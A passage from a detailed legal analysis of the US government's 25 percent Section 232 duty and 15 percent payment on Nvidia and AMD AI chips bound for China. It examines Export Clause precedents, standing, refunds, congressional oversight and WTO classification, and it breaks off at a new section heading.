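The first argument against the duty is that it doesn't match the threat Trump cited, which was dependence on foreign factories to meet American demand. H200s imported for use in American data centers add to that dependence but are usually not taxed, while the 25 percent duty applies to H200s that stop briefly at an American laboratory on their way to China and don't add to it. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*, a law firm alert, describes the tariff as one on goods not intended for use in the United States.

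Trade figures suggest that the domestic side of the duty is very small. Hsiao (2026) reports in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* that importers paid almost none of the duty on the $143.2 billion of computer processing units that entered the United States in the first half of 2026. Hsiao credits the data center exemption, but the narrow performance bands are also part of the reason. Nvidia's main Blackwell data center chips are too powerful for either band, so importers would owe nothing on them even without an exemption. One would expect a tariff meant to reduce reliance on foreign AI chips to cover the newest ones.

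BIS's testing rule creates a further problem for the government, because it routes China-bound H200s through the United States. A tariff normally adjusts imports by discouraging them, but here the government first required the imports and then charged for them. The Congressional Research Service suggests that a court might see this as "adjusting imports to impose tariffs", the reverse of what Section 232 permits. Dong adds that the Supreme Court looks at how a tax works in practice and gives its label little weight, and quotes Trump as saying that the government was getting a quarter of the chips "in terms of the dollar value".

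The Congressional Research Service also points out that the first version of the arrangement became public in August 2025, four months before the secretary's report. This timing argument is weaker than the others, because the investigation had been open since April and the August announcement concerned a different chip and a different rate. The December announcement of a 25 percent charge is more damaging, because it came two weeks before the report recommended a 25 percent tariff.

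The government can argue that the duty is not formally a charge on exports to China, because it can reach some domestic buyers and exempts chips made in the United States. It can add that the duty gives companies some reason to move production to America. It can also argue that the exemptions fit the secretary's finding, recorded in the Federal Register, that imports of AI chips threaten national security when they do not help build up the American technology supply chain. On that theory, an H200 sold to an American startup helps and one sold to a Chinese cloud company does not, so the duty applies only to the Chinese sale.

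That finding is probably the government's best support. It explains why Trump exempted chips that help American industry, but not how importing a chip on its way to China makes the United States less secure. The danger comes from the chip's use abroad, and Congress gave the president a different statute, ECRA, to address that. The duty also gives companies little incentive to build chips in the United States while most American buyers can import them without paying it.

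Courts have often deferred to presidents on Section 232. In 2021, for example, a federal appeals court upheld Trump's decision to double the tariff on Turkish steel in *Transpacific Steel v. United States*, although he had acted after the statute's deadlines. The Supreme Court has since told judges, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), to interpret statutes themselves rather than defer to an agency's reading. That case concerned agencies, and it is unclear how far it applies to a president acting under a tariff law.

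The result may depend on which documents a court is willing to consider. On the proclamation alone, the duty looks like an unusually narrow import tariff, which a court would probably uphold under *Algonquin*. But if the court also considers the testing rule and Trump's December announcement, the duty looks like a charge for selling to China, and the court would have to read "adjust" very broadly to cover it. The second view describes the transaction better because the importer can't choose where the testing takes place.

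### The unpublished report and the broader tariff

The secretary's report of December 22, 2025 could strengthen or weaken the government's case. Section 232 requires the Commerce Department to publish such reports in the Federal Register but sets no deadline, and the Congressional Research Service found no public copy as of March 23, 2026. Outsiders therefore know the findings mainly through Trump's summary. If the full report analyzes chips that pass through the United States on their way to China, the duty has a factual basis that the proclamation does not show. If it discusses only shortages at home, challengers will have better evidence that the duty has nothing to do with the threat.

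The secretary was also due to give Trump a separate update on the market for data center chips on July 1, 2026, so that he could decide whether to change the tariff. *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had not published the update by August 27. That breaks no rule, because Trump ordered the secretary to give him the update but did not order its publication.

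The January duty was meant to be only the first phase. For the second phase, after trade negotiations, the secretary recommended broader semiconductor tariffs at a "significant" rate, with relief for companies that invest in American production. On September 2, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed that the administration was drafting these tariffs. The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026) quotes him as promising that "if you build here, you don't pay", and cites a Politico report that the tariffs might extend to laptops, game consoles and data center servers.

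No broader chip tariff was in force by early December 2026. But Trump used Section 232 in August to impose a 15 percent tariff on products made from polysilicon, a raw material for solar panels and chips, according to The Korea Times' *Trump signs proclamation imposing 15% tariff on polysilicon derivative products* (2026). The administration has also proposed tariffs under another trade law against countries it accuses of producing too much. Those tariffs exclude semiconductors because Section 232 already covers them, as 안 (2026) reports in the Korean newspaper *Electronic Times*.

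A second phase like the one Lutnick described would help the government in court. If many American buyers paid a tariff on foreign chips, and companies could avoid it by building factories in the United States, the 25 percent duty would look more like part of an effort to change what the country imports. Lutnick's plan gives manufacturers a much clearer reason to move production than the January duty does.

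American technology companies are lobbying against tariffs on data center chips. The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, estimates in *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026) that a 25 percent tariff on chips and servers for data centers would cost the United States about $180 billion a year in lost investment and output. The group has an interest in a high figure because it wants the administration to keep the data center exemption in any future tariff and extend it to sites below 100 megawatts. That extension would remove the clearest example of an American buyer who owes the duty today, leaving the government with even fewer domestic payers to show a judge.

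## Checking the charge against the constitutional ban on export taxes

Congress could pass the missing statute, but legislation could not cure a breach of the Export Clause, which limits Congress itself: "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." The clause does not define a tax or specify when exporting begins, so most of the law on it comes from about ten Supreme Court decisions.

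### Why the 1787 Convention banned export taxes

The southern states at the Constitutional Convention depended on selling crops such as tobacco abroad, and they expected the northern states to control Congress. George Mason of Virginia counted eight northern states against five southern ones, with 36 votes to 29 in one house. That majority could have funded the government by taxing southern crops. As Judge Ho (2022) recounts in *Trafigura Trading v. United States*, Pierce Butler of South Carolina said he would never agree to a power to tax exports, and Roger Sherman of Connecticut warned that such a power "would shipwreck the whole".

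Some delegates wanted Congress to have the power to tax exports. Alexander Hamilton called exports "fit objects of moderate taxation", and James Madison, although a Virginian, thought the power was proper. A group of northern delegates eventually agreed to ban export taxes. In return, a group of southern delegates agreed that Congress could regulate commerce by a simple majority instead of the larger majority the South had wanted.

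The Convention also voted down two weaker versions of the ban. Madison proposed allowing export taxes that two-thirds of each house approved. Another proposal would have banned only export taxes meant to raise revenue, leaving Congress free to tax exports to regulate trade. A government that defends a chip levy as a security measure is asking for much the same exception.

Congress can ban chip exports to China, but that power doesn't give the government the right to charge for them. Eric Talley, a law professor at Columbia, gave Fortune an economic argument for the 15 percent payment. He said a complete ban works like a tax of "infinity percent", so a 15 percent levy is milder than the ban it replaces. The economics is right, but the delegates who wrote the Constitution kept the two powers separate. In the same compromise, they gave Congress the power to regulate commerce, which covers export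 bans, and denied it the power to tax exports.

### Taxes that burden the act of exporting

In *Turpin v. Burgess* (1886), the Supreme Court said the clause forbids Congress to tax goods because their owner is exporting them or intends to, or to tax them while they are on their way out of the country. A general tax imposed earlier is lawful, even if the goods later go abroad.

The ban extends to taxes on paperwork and services that exporters must use. *Fairbank v. United States* (1901) concerned a stamp tax on bills of lading, the receipts that carriers issue for cargo. Congress had set the tax at 10 cents for exports and one cent for domestic shipments. Because every shipment needs a bill of lading, the Court found that the export stamp was in effect a duty on the goods and struck it down. It held that Congress may not tax any exported product, even if it taxes all of them alike, and rejected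 the government's argument that the clause only stopped Congress from favoring some states over others.

A tax can violate the ban even if it doesn't single out exports. In *Thames & Mersey Marine Insurance v. United States* (1915), the government had collected half a cent on each dollar of marine insurance premiums, whether or not the cargo was leaving the country. The Court barred the tax on policies that covered exports because exporters need insurance for the voyage, and taxing it burdens them as much as taxing the cargo.

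In *United States v. International Business Machines Corp.* (1996), the government asked the Supreme Court to abandon that rule. Federal law imposed a 4% tax on premiums paid to certain foreign insurers, and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had applied it to policies on IBM's shipments to its foreign subsidiaries. The government conceded that the 1915 ruling covered the case, but argued that courts should now allow any tax that treats exports and other goods alike. The Court refused by six votes to two, holding that Congress may not tax goods in export transit at all, even through a general tax.

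The majority acknowledged that the Supreme Court had never carefully defined how closely a tax must relate to exported goods before it counts as a tax on them, and it left that question open. Justice Kennedy, in dissent, thought that insurance was a separate service that Congress could tax. The open question matters for chips because a court asked to treat a charge at the import stage as an export tax would have to answer it.

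The ban on export taxes allows taxes on production and profit. In *Cornell v. Coyne* (1904), the Court upheld a tax of one cent a pound on filled cheese, which is made with a fat other than butterfat, even though the manufacturer had made the cheese under an export contract. Every maker of filled cheese owed the same tax, and it applied before export began. In *Peck v. Lowe* (1918), the Court upheld a one percent tax on the net income of a company that mostly exported. That tax applied to all corporations and only to income left after the year's costs, so an exporter that lost money owed nothing.

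A few hours' difference in when a sale takes place can decide whether the ban applies. *A. G. Spalding & Bros. v. Edwards* (1923) concerned a three percent tax on sales of sporting goods, applied to baseball equipment sold abroad. The Court held that exporting begins when the seller hands the goods to the export carrier. Ownership passed to the buyer at that moment, so the sale was part of the export and Congress could not tax it.

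### Fees that match a service

The clause bans taxes and duties on exports, but the government can still charge exporters for something it provides. The leading case is *Pace v. Burgess* (1876). Congress taxed tobacco but exempted exports, and to prevent fraud it required exporters to put a stamp on each package. Each stamp cost 25 cents at first and 10 cents later. The Court upheld the charge because it did not depend on the quantity or value of the tobacco in the package and was not excessive compared with the cost of running the exemption.

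In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court relied on that earlier case to strike down a harbor maintenance tax on exports. Shippers paid 0.125 percent of the value of their cargo into a fund for dredging and other port work. The government called this a user fee, but the justices unanimously held that a fee must "fairly match" the exporter's use of the service. The cost of serving a ship depends on factors such as its size and time in port, and cargo value is a poor guide to either. An exporter would have owed $37,500 on $30 million of chips and perhaps a few dollars on a container of cheap shoes, for using the same channel and berth.

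A charge can be an unconstitutional export tax even if it funds work related to the export. Trafigura, a commodity trader, paid more than $4 million on about 50 million barrels of American crude oil, at 8 or 9 cents a barrel. The money went into a fund that capped companies' liability for oil spills and also paid for environmental assessments, research and university grants. Ho concluded that the charge was a tax because exporters were paying for benefits to society at large, whereas a user fee buys a specific service for the person who pays it.

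The Trafigura ruling carries less weight than the Supreme Court's. A second judge agreed only with the result, and the third, Judge Graves, wanted a trial on whether the charge was a genuine fee, as the Texas Lawbook reported. The Justice Department (2022) told Congress that it disagreed with parts of the reasoning but would not ask the Supreme Court to review the case. The IRS then said it would stop collecting the tax on exported oil, according to EY's *IRS will acquiesce in Fifth Circuit decision* (2023).

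### The 15 percent payment and chips that never touch American soil

The 15 percent payment looks like a tax under these cases. It rises with the price of the chips, the government provides no service in return, and it applies because the chips are going to China. Erik Jensen, a law professor at Case Western Reserve University who has written a history of the clause, told Fortune that he could not see how anyone could describe it as a user fee. The payment also does not resemble the income tax in *Peck*, since Nvidia would owe 15 percent of its Chinese revenue even in a year when it lost money.

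The Supreme Court also relied on the ban in February 2026, when it ruled that the emergency powers statute did not authorize tariffs. According to the Federalist Society's summary of the opinion, one of the Court's reasons was that the statute covers exports as well as imports, so reading it to allow taxes would make it partly unconstitutional.

The government's best answer is that sellers can ship the H20 to China straight from Taiwan, where TSMC makes it. The clause protects articles "exported from any State", and a chip shipped that way has not left any American state. Dong notes that some cases support this narrower reading but that the Supreme Court has not settled the point.

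A challenger could reply that the government can't require a license for a sale as an American export and then charge for it as a foreign shipment. ECRA weakens that reply because it lists exports and "reexports" separately, and American rules use "reexport" for goods that move from one foreign country to another. The history also favors the government. The southern delegates wanted to protect what their own states produced, and a levy on chips made in Taiwan takes no money from American farms or factories, although it does take some from the designers in California.

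The clause probably doesn't cover H20s that go directly from Taiwan to China, but it would cover any that Nvidia sent from a warehouse in the United States. Congress might therefore be able to impose a 15 percent tax on the direct sales, but it has not done so, and the payment remains unlawful because no statute authorizes it.

### The 25 percent duty and the missing refund

Unlike the H20, the H200 stops in the United States for a security review. heise's *AI Chips for China*, drawing on Wall Street Journal reporting, describes this review as a way around the ban on export taxes. But the stop means that the chips leave from an American state, so the geographical defense available for the H20 doesn't apply.

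When goods pass through the United States in this way and leave unused, the importer can normally claim back 99 percent of the import duty, a refund called drawback. Testing does not count as use. In the earlier example of 1,000 chips with a declared value of $20,000 each, the importer would pay $5 million on arrival and recover $4.95 million after shipping the chips to China, leaving the government with $50,000.

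The sixth clause of Trump's proclamation, as published in the Federal Register, rules out that refund, and U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Section 232 Import Duties on Semiconductors and their Derivative Products* repeats the rule in its instructions to importers. The importer in the example therefore pays the whole $5 million.

Denying a refund does not by itself violate the Export Clause. Under *Cornell*, the government may keep a general tax it collected before the goods began their journey abroad, and Congress created these refunds, known as drawback, by statute as a convenience to trade. The denial is still relevant as evidence because almost all of the duty's revenue from sales to China depends on clause six.

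Importers may also be able to avoid the duty under a US tariff law that lets certain goods enter temporarily without payment if the importer posts a bond (a financial guarantee) and the goods leave, usually within a year. One category covers articles that enter solely for testing. The annex to the proclamation keeps these provisions available for chips, and goods under bond are inside US customs territory, where BIS requires the testing to take place. It is unclear whether an H200 would qualify, because the bond procedure excludes goods imported for sale, and customs officers might apply that exclusion to chips that will be sold in China. If they accepted the bond, most of the constitutional problem would disappear, along with most of the revenue.

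### How close Nufarm comes

The nearest precedent on an import duty of this kind involved Nufarm, which imported chemicals from Australia and the Netherlands under a temporary import bond, processed them into a herbicide in the United States and sold it in Canada. Exporting the herbicide would ordinarily have canceled the duty on the chemicals. But the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) made an exception to stop companies from using one member country as a duty-free route into another. Under that exception, the United States waived its duty only up to the amount that Canada or Mexico charged. Canada charged nothing on the herbicide, so Nufarm owed the full US duty.

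Nufarm argued that the duty was a tax on exports, since it owed the money only because it had shipped the chemicals to Canada. Wallach (2007), in *Nufarm Ams., Inc. v. United States*, rejected the claim at the Court of International Trade. A federal appeals court agreed in *Nufarm America's, Inc. v. United States* (Rader, 2008), which distinguished between imposing a duty and assessing it. Nufarm became liable when the chemicals entered the country, and the later export only determined how much it had to pay and when.

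The government can argue that the chip duty is easier to defend because importers owe it and pay it on arrival, before any export. The other facts are less favorable to the government.

| | Nufarm's chemicals | H200s bound for China |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | The ordinary rate for that class of chemical, 9.3 percent in the 2000 tariff schedule | A special 25 percent on two narrow bands of chips |
| Treatment of goods that stay | Importers owe the same duty | Importers are exempt for most American uses |
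| Reason for entering the United States | The company chose to process the goods there | BIS requires testing there |
| What leaves | A new product | The same chips |
| Relief on export | Full waiver, except for sales to Canada and Mexico | No drawback |

Both the trial judge, Wallach, and the government's lawyers relied on facts that don't apply to the chip duty. The first issue for Wallach was whether the duty fell "on all imports alike". When Nufarm asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, the Justice Department's brief in opposition in *Nufarm America's Inc. v. United States*, by Garre, Katsas and colleagues, cited the rule from *Cornell* that exporters must bear the ordinary taxes on all similar property. It added that the herbicide did not exist when the duty attached to the chemicals, and that Nufarm had chosen to defer payment. A chip importer's lawyer could now quote much of that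 brief against the government.

*Nufarm* establishes that an import duty can remain an import duty even when the importer always planned to export the goods. It doesn't decide whether the government may design an import duty to fall mainly on goods that will be exported.

### Import duty or export tax

The harder of the two *Turpin* tests for a challenger to meet is whether the goods are already being exported. Under *Spalding*, exporting starts when the seller hands the goods to the export carrier. An H200 goes to a carrier bound for China after the laboratory test, and the importer has paid the duty by then. The Congressional Research Service gives the opposing view, that chips which enter only in order to leave are in the course of exportation from the start. That view would extend *Spalding* considerably, because the journey before the test is also an ordinary import.

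The other test, whether the government charges the duty because the owner intends to export, favors the challenger more. To get an exemption, an importer has to declare the chips under one of seven tariff headings, each covering a use in the United States, so chips bound for export don't qualify. An importer owes no duty on an H200 going to a large data center in Texas but 25 percent on an identical one going to Shanghai. The 10-cent stamp tax in *Fairbank* also favored domestic shipments, though by a much smaller margin.

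The government would again point to the few domestic buyers who owe the duty and to American-made chips, which are not subject to it even when their makers export them. The point about American-made chips is weak because, under *Fairbank*, a tax on one article of export is as unconstitutional as a tax on all of them. The point about domestic buyers is stronger, but the government would need evidence that a significant number of such buyers exist.

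How a court weighs these arguments depends on whether it looks past the form of the charge. In *U.S. Shoe*, the Supreme Court repeated its instruction from *Pace* to "regard things rather than names" and ignored the government's description of the harbor charge. By that standard, the challenger has the better argument on chips bound for China, since nearly everything about the arrangement ties the payment to the export. The result is still uncertain because the Supreme Court has never used the Export Clause to strike down a charge that the government collected when goods entered the country. The appeals court that decided *Nufarm* would also probably hear any appeal, and it might extend its reasoning about when liability arises.

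A successful challenge would not necessarily end the duty. In *U.S. Shoe*, the Court struck down the harbor tax only as it applied to exports, and the government still collects it on imports. Under a similar ruling on chips, importers would get refunds for H200s that went to China, but the few domestic buyers who owe the duty would still have to pay it.

### Whether the duty could count as an inspection fee

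A charge on exports is lawful if it pays for a service, so the government might describe the 25 percent as a fee for the security review. The Constitution lets states impose charges on imports and exports that are "absolutely necessary" to carry out their inspection laws. The clause that binds Congress has no such exception, but the user-fee cases allow roughly the same thing.

The duty is too large to count as a fee for testing the chips. In the 1,000-chip example, the duty is $5,000 a chip, while the laboratory charges $200 to test one. The duty is 25 times the cost of testing the whole shipment, and 500 times the cost of testing a sample of 50. It also rises with the value of the chips, while the cost of testing does not. The harbor tax failed for that kind of mismatch, even though its rate was only one-eighth of one percent.

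The duty does not pay for the test either, since the private laboratory bills the seller separately. According to the Congressional Research Service, the administration does not appear to have claimed that the duty is a user fee, and the proclamation describes it as ad valorem.

The argument is harder to sustain if it treats the license itself as the benefit. Permission to sell in China could be worth far more to a chip company than 25 percent of the chips' import value, and the Supreme Court has described user fees as payment for government "services, facilities, or benefits". But in *Pace* the Court compared the price of the stamp with the cost of running the exemption, not with the tax the exporter saved. If the value of permission were the measure, Congress could ban any export and then sell exceptions for whatever exporters would pay, and the Export Clause would no longer protect them.

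### Countries that allow export taxes by law

The American ban is unusual. Many countries tax exports, most often farm goods and raw materials. They usually charge every exporter of a product instead of negotiating with chosen companies. In the 1960s and 1970s, export taxes supplied between 10 and 40 percent of tax revenue in several countries, including Uganda, Nigeria and Thailand, according to an International Monetary Fund study cited by Fortune.

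Argentina's constitution lists export duties among the nation's sources of revenue but gives Congress the power to impose them. The Supreme Court enforced that condition in *Camaronera Patagónica* (2014), a case brought by a shrimp company. The economy ministry had imposed export duties by resolution in 2002, relying on a customs code that let the executive set them. The court held that an export duty is a tax, and that the ministry's duties were invalid because Congress had given the executive no maximum rate and no clear policy to follow. But Congress had ratified the duties in a law that took effect in August 2002, so the company owed them from then on.

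Under those rules the 15 percent payment would fail in Argentina too, since no law supports it. The 25 percent duty would also be open to attack, because Section 232 sets no maximum rate. But Argentina's Congress can fix such defects with an ordinary law, as it did when it made the shrimp duties lawful for the future. Making an export tax lawful in the United States would normally require two-thirds of both houses of Congress to propose a constitutional amendment and three-quarters of the states to ratify it.

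## Finding who can challenge the charge in court

The Argentine export duties reached a court because a shrimp company that owed them sued. To sue in an American federal court, a plaintiff must have "standing", which means showing a concrete injury that has happened or is about to happen, a link between the injury and the challenged act, and a good chance that a ruling would repair the harm.

### Why the payers have little reason to sue

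An importer that has paid the 25 percent duty on an H200 can easily prove an injury. But if it wins, it could lose its license, because the government could refuse to license sales that it can no longer charge for, as the Congressional Research Service points out. If the seller in the earlier example buys the 1,000 chips for the declared $20 million and sells them for $30 million, it keeps $4.8 million after $5 million in duty and $200,000 for testing. A refund would roughly double that profit, but losing the license would end the profit on every later order. United States Shoe didn't risk losing a license when it sued over the harbor tax, because exporting shoes doesn't require one.

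Nvidia has even less basis to sue over the 15 percent payment, which it says it never made. It may have less reason than before to keep quiet about the duty, because a license is worth little while shipments are stopped, but it still needs BIS's approval for other sales.

Some importers, such as a company that owes the duty on H200s for a small American data center, don't need BIS's permission for anything, so they have no license to lose. Such a company could argue that Section 232 does not authorize the charge. But because its own chips are ordinary imports, it is badly placed to argue that the duty really targets exports, and it could not use the Export Clause.

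### Injuries from the charge and injuries from the license

Dong lists many other possible plaintiffs. Some lose money because of the charge, and others because BIS lets the chips go to China. Striking down the charge alone would help only the first group.

| Possible plaintiff | Injury | Source of the injury | Effect of striking down only the charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese buyers, such as Alibaba | Higher prices | Charge | Possibly cheaper chips |
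| States that tax Nvidia or AMD | Lower corporate tax receipts | Charge | Slightly higher receipts |
| Rival chipmakers in China, such as Huawei | Lost sales | License | Cheaper competition from Nvidia |
| Cloud firms with Chinese customers | Customers who buy chips instead of renting them | License | The same, or more lost business |
| AI developers, such as OpenAI | Stronger Chinese competitors | License | The same, or stronger competitors |
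| Chip customers outside China | Delays or higher prices | License | No relief |

The Chinese buyers have a straightforward case for standing, because the Supreme Court held in *General Motors v. Tracy* (1997) that a customer can challenge a tax on its supplier. But Dong thinks they would almost certainly rather pay the charge and get the chips than sue.

A state could argue that the charge injures it by reducing its tax revenue. Most states multiply a company's net income by the share of its sales made in the state, then apply the state's tax rate. If the charge cuts income by $5 million, the state accounts for a tenth of sales and the rate is 9 percent, the state loses $45,000. The Supreme Court accepted "a loss of specific tax revenues" as an injury when Wyoming was losing revenue from a coal tax. But in *United States v. Texas* (2023) it warned that standing is harder to show when a federal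 policy affects state revenue only indirectly. The state would also have trouble if the government had allowed the sales to China only because of the charge. Without the charge, those sales would not happen, and it is unclear whether that would leave the state better off.

Dong's theory for the other plaintiffs relies on that same bargain. If BIS would not have granted the licenses without the payment, the unlawful payment caused every injury that the licenses cause. Part of this theory has good support in *Federal Election Commission v. Akins* (1998), where the Supreme Court held that people hurt by a decision made on an improper legal ground can sue even if the agency might lawfully reach the same result again.

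A rival would have difficulty showing that the license would be invalid without the payment. Nvidia's testimony that it shipped H20s without paying suggests that those licenses did not depend on the money. For the H200, a court could cancel the duty and leave BIS's licensing rule in place. Huawei would then compete against the same H200s, and Nvidia could sell them for less. To get a useful remedy, a rival has to persuade the court to treat the duty and the rule as one decision and strike down both.

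These injuries are also harder to prove because there have been few shipments. In a May 5 letter, Senator Coons asked the commerce secretary how many H200s had reached China by the end of April, a question he had already raised at a hearing (Senator Coons's office, 2026). An imminent injury can be enough for standing, but it is hard to show one while shipments are stopped. American chip customers face a further obstacle because sellers must certify that their exports won't delay orders from the United States.

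Dong also suggests that trade associations could sue on behalf of their members. The Semiconductor Industry Association would be an awkward plaintiff because Nvidia, AMD and Intel all belong to it. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, has a clearer interest in keeping powerful chips out of China, though it would need at least one member that has standing itself.

### What the courts can review

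People usually challenge a federal agency's decision under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside decisions that are arbitrary or unlawful. ECRA exempts BIS from that review. A rival chipmaker therefore can't ask a judge to cancel an H200 license on the ground that BIS ignored evidence about the buyer's military ties.

Plaintiffs can still bring a narrower claim when an agency plainly exceeds its powers and breaks a "clear and mandatory" statutory ban. Dong argues that ECRA's ban on license fees qualifies, and that the plaintiffs in two earlier cases against BIS had no such specific command to cite. The Supreme Court has kept this route very narrow, and in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025) it compared such a claim to a Hail Mary pass, a desperate long throw in American football.

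The ban fairly clearly covers the 15 percent payment if the government charged it as the price of a license. Whether it covers the 25 percent duty is much less clear, because that depends on the broad reading of "in connection with". The claim is therefore strongest against the 15 percent payment, but Nvidia says it never made that payment.

ECRA does not bar constitutional claims. Dong cites *Webster v. Doe* (1988), in which the Supreme Court let a dismissed CIA employee bring constitutional claims even though the statute left dismissals to the agency's director. An Export Clause claim should also be allowed. Dong's other constitutional argument, that the president took Congress's power to tax, is weaker because the Court held in *Dalton v. Specter* (1994) that a president who exceeds a statute does not automatically violate the Constitution.

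The duty comes from Section 232, so ECRA's exemption does not protect it. Judges can review a president's use of Section 232 for a clear misreading of the statute, a serious procedural error or action beyond the power Congress gave. The case has to go to the Court of International Trade in New York, which has exclusive jurisdiction over suits against the United States that arise from tariff laws. In *Learning Resources*, the Supreme Court ordered the toy company's suit dismissed because the company had filed it in an ordinary district court, and decided the issue in a companion case from the trade court.

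Importers use the trade court regularly, including to dispute Section 232 tariffs. Husch Blackwell's *Fastener Importer Disputes CBP's Valuation Methodology for Section 232 Tariffs* describes a suit by an Illinois company over how customs officers value the steel in its screws. In August 2026, 25 states also sued there over tariffs of 10 or 12.5 percent on goods from 60 trading partners, according to Xinhua's *25 U.S. states sue Trump administration over Section 301 tariffs* (2026). Those tariffs cover most of what a state buys from abroad, but states don't buy the H200s that are exported to China.

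This division of jurisdiction is a serious problem for rivals who want the license canceled. Challenges to BIS's licensing normally go to a district court, which may lack the power to rule on the tariff, while the trade court may lack power over the license.

### The lawsuits so far

The only suit over the payments themselves appears to be against Nvidia, not the government. Two shareholders filed it in Delaware on January 14, 2026, the day Trump signed the proclamation. *Nvidia Sued In Del. For US 'Tax' On Chip Deal With China* (Montgomery, 2026) reports that they alleged unlawful agreements and possible conflicts of interest. They asked for company records and did not ask the court to cancel the arrangement.

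Delaware law lets shareholders inspect records to investigate possible wrongdoing, and they often use what they find to sue the directors on the company's behalf. Such a suit against Nvidia's directors would be hard to win. Nvidia's general counsel says the company refused the first payment, and directors do little wrong by paying a customs duty that a proclamation requires. A judge might comment on whether the charge is lawful, but a judgment against the directors would not stop the government from collecting it.

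An Intel investor went further in a related dispute, suing Intel's chief executive and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in March 2026 over the company's sale of a 10 percent stake to the government. The docket also lists the Commerce Department as a defendant (Bloomberg Government, *Howard Lutnick, Intel CEO Sued Over Firm's Sale of 10% to US*, 2026).

Nvidia shareholders filed more suits in November 2026, after reports that American intelligence agencies believed a woman close to Jensen Huang, the company's chief executive, was working for China. None of these suits appears to challenge the duty. *Nvidia Derivative Suit Names Jensen Huang, Others* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) describes one that concerns Nvidia's statements about Megaspeed, a Singapore customer the US government is investigating.

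### How refunds would work

After *Learning Resources*, importers were owed about $166 billion. Customs had refunded roughly $100 billion of that by early August 2026, and its new refund system had handled 252,496 declarations by the end of July, according to ANI's *US Refunds $100B in Voided Trump Tariffs* (2026).

The rest has been harder to recover. A trade court judge ordered refunds for every importer, including those that had never sued, and the government appealed. It argues that a 2025 Supreme Court ruling bars orders that benefit everyone. It also argues that once an entry's "liquidation", the final calculation of duty, has become final, customs can reopen the entry only if a court orders it for that particular importer (International Trade Insights, *Court of International Trade (CIT)*). In November, lawyers for a class of importers asked for automatic refunds (Rogelberg, 2026,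 *Despite Trump administration's efforts to limit tariff refunds*).

Refunding the chip duty would be much simpler, since few companies have paid it and their entries are listed under a separate tariff code. If a court struck down the duty only for exports, importers would also have to show which chips had left the country. The refund would go to the importer, even if its customer had borne the cost. An importer that had raised its price from $30 million to $35 million to cover the duty would get the $5 million back, and its Chinese customer could claim a share only if their contract provided for one.

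An importer that never sues may get nothing, and it can't wait long. Liquidation usually comes about ten months after entry, so chips that arrived in March 2026 would be liquidated in January 2027. Suits of this kind in the trade court also have a two-year time limit, so a company that paid in March 2026 would probably have to sue by March 2028, while Trump is still in office and could retaliate over licenses.

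If AMD made any 15 percent payments, it would have more time to sue. Claims for money that the government took without authority, like the one in *Clapp*, now go to the Court of Federal Claims, where the limit is six years. AMD could wait until the next administration to sue.

### Congress as the other check

If no suitable plaintiff comes forward, the Congressional Research Service expects Congress's response to determine in practice whether such arrangements continue. One bill, H.R. 6875, would bar licenses for certain chips to China and other "countries of concern" unless Congress approved each license by joint resolution. The president could then no longer offer such a license in return for a charge, though the bill would not ban the charge itself.

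The Senate's annual defense bill, S. 4784, may offer a better chance of passage because Congress treats it as essential. According to Mollenkamp (2026), in *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify*, a proposed amendment would ban exports of certain very powerful chips to countries of concern and require security features that reveal diversion. A ban that covered the H200 would end the duty's revenue from China. Either bill would have to be reintroduced if it does not become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Trump could also veto either one, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house.

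Congress can also investigate. On November 12, Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Richard Neal, the senior Democrats on the two tax-writing committees, opened an inquiry into what they called an "unconstitutional export tax". In a letter published by the Senate Finance Committee (2026), they told Lutnick to preserve records on Nvidia's licenses and on the tariff investigation, including the unpublished report of December 22, 2025. Most of the legal challenges would need to prove that officials designed the duty as the price of the licenses, and those records could show whether they did.

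Representative Gregory Meeks told MS NOW, "They were trying to do something illegal" (Palmer, 2026, *Trump Hit With Explosive Claim After Secret Testimony*). Meeks says Teter rejected the first proposal as illegal and unconstitutional. Huang, however, says the charge is "a regulation", not a revenue share or an agreement (ABC News, 2026, *'This is only the beginning'*). The committee had not released Teter's transcript by December 6. Even if Meeks's account is accurate, Teter was condemning a direct share of the proceeds and may view the tariff that replaced it differently.

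Evidence of what Trump and Huang agreed to may be incomplete. Huang said under oath that he regularly deletes his text messages, but promised to preserve future messages with the president and senior officials, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks Issues Statement on Transcribed Interview with NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026).

As minority members, Wyden, Neal and Meeks could ask for documents but not issue subpoenas on their own. That changes in January 2027, when Democrats take control of Congress and Meeks is due to become chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee.

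The House could also try to sue. Individual members generally can't, because the Supreme Court held in *Raines v. Byrd* (1997) that a loss of legislative power did not give them standing. In 2020, a federal appeals court let the House as a body challenge Trump's spending on a border wall without an appropriation, and the House could make a similar complaint about a charge that no statute authorizes. But the Supreme Court vacated that ruling after the dispute ended, so the House would have to establish standing again.

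## Classifying the charge under world trade rules

Another government can challenge the American charges at the WTO even if no company sues in an American court. Its case would rest on the GATT, which has separate rules for export restrictions, export duties, fees and import duties. A 25 percent duty on chip exports to all countries could comply with the GATT, while a 25 percent fee for an export license almost certainly could not. The outcome therefore depends on how a WTO panel classifies the charge.

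A charge's classification doesn't depend on the name a government gives it. In *China – Auto Parts* (2008), the United States, Canada and the European Communities challenged a 25 percent charge that China called a customs duty and collected on imported parts built into cars with a high share of foreign content. The Appellate Body held that a charge is a customs duty if the obligation to pay arises because goods enter the country. China's charge depended on what a factory later did with the parts, so it was an internal tax.

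By that test, the 25 percent duty is an import duty, because the importer owes it on entry and has to claim any exemption then. The 15 percent payment depends on a sale to China, which makes it look like an export charge. A complaining government could dispute either classification, so both charges are worth testing under all four labels.

### Why an export tax escapes the ban on export restrictions

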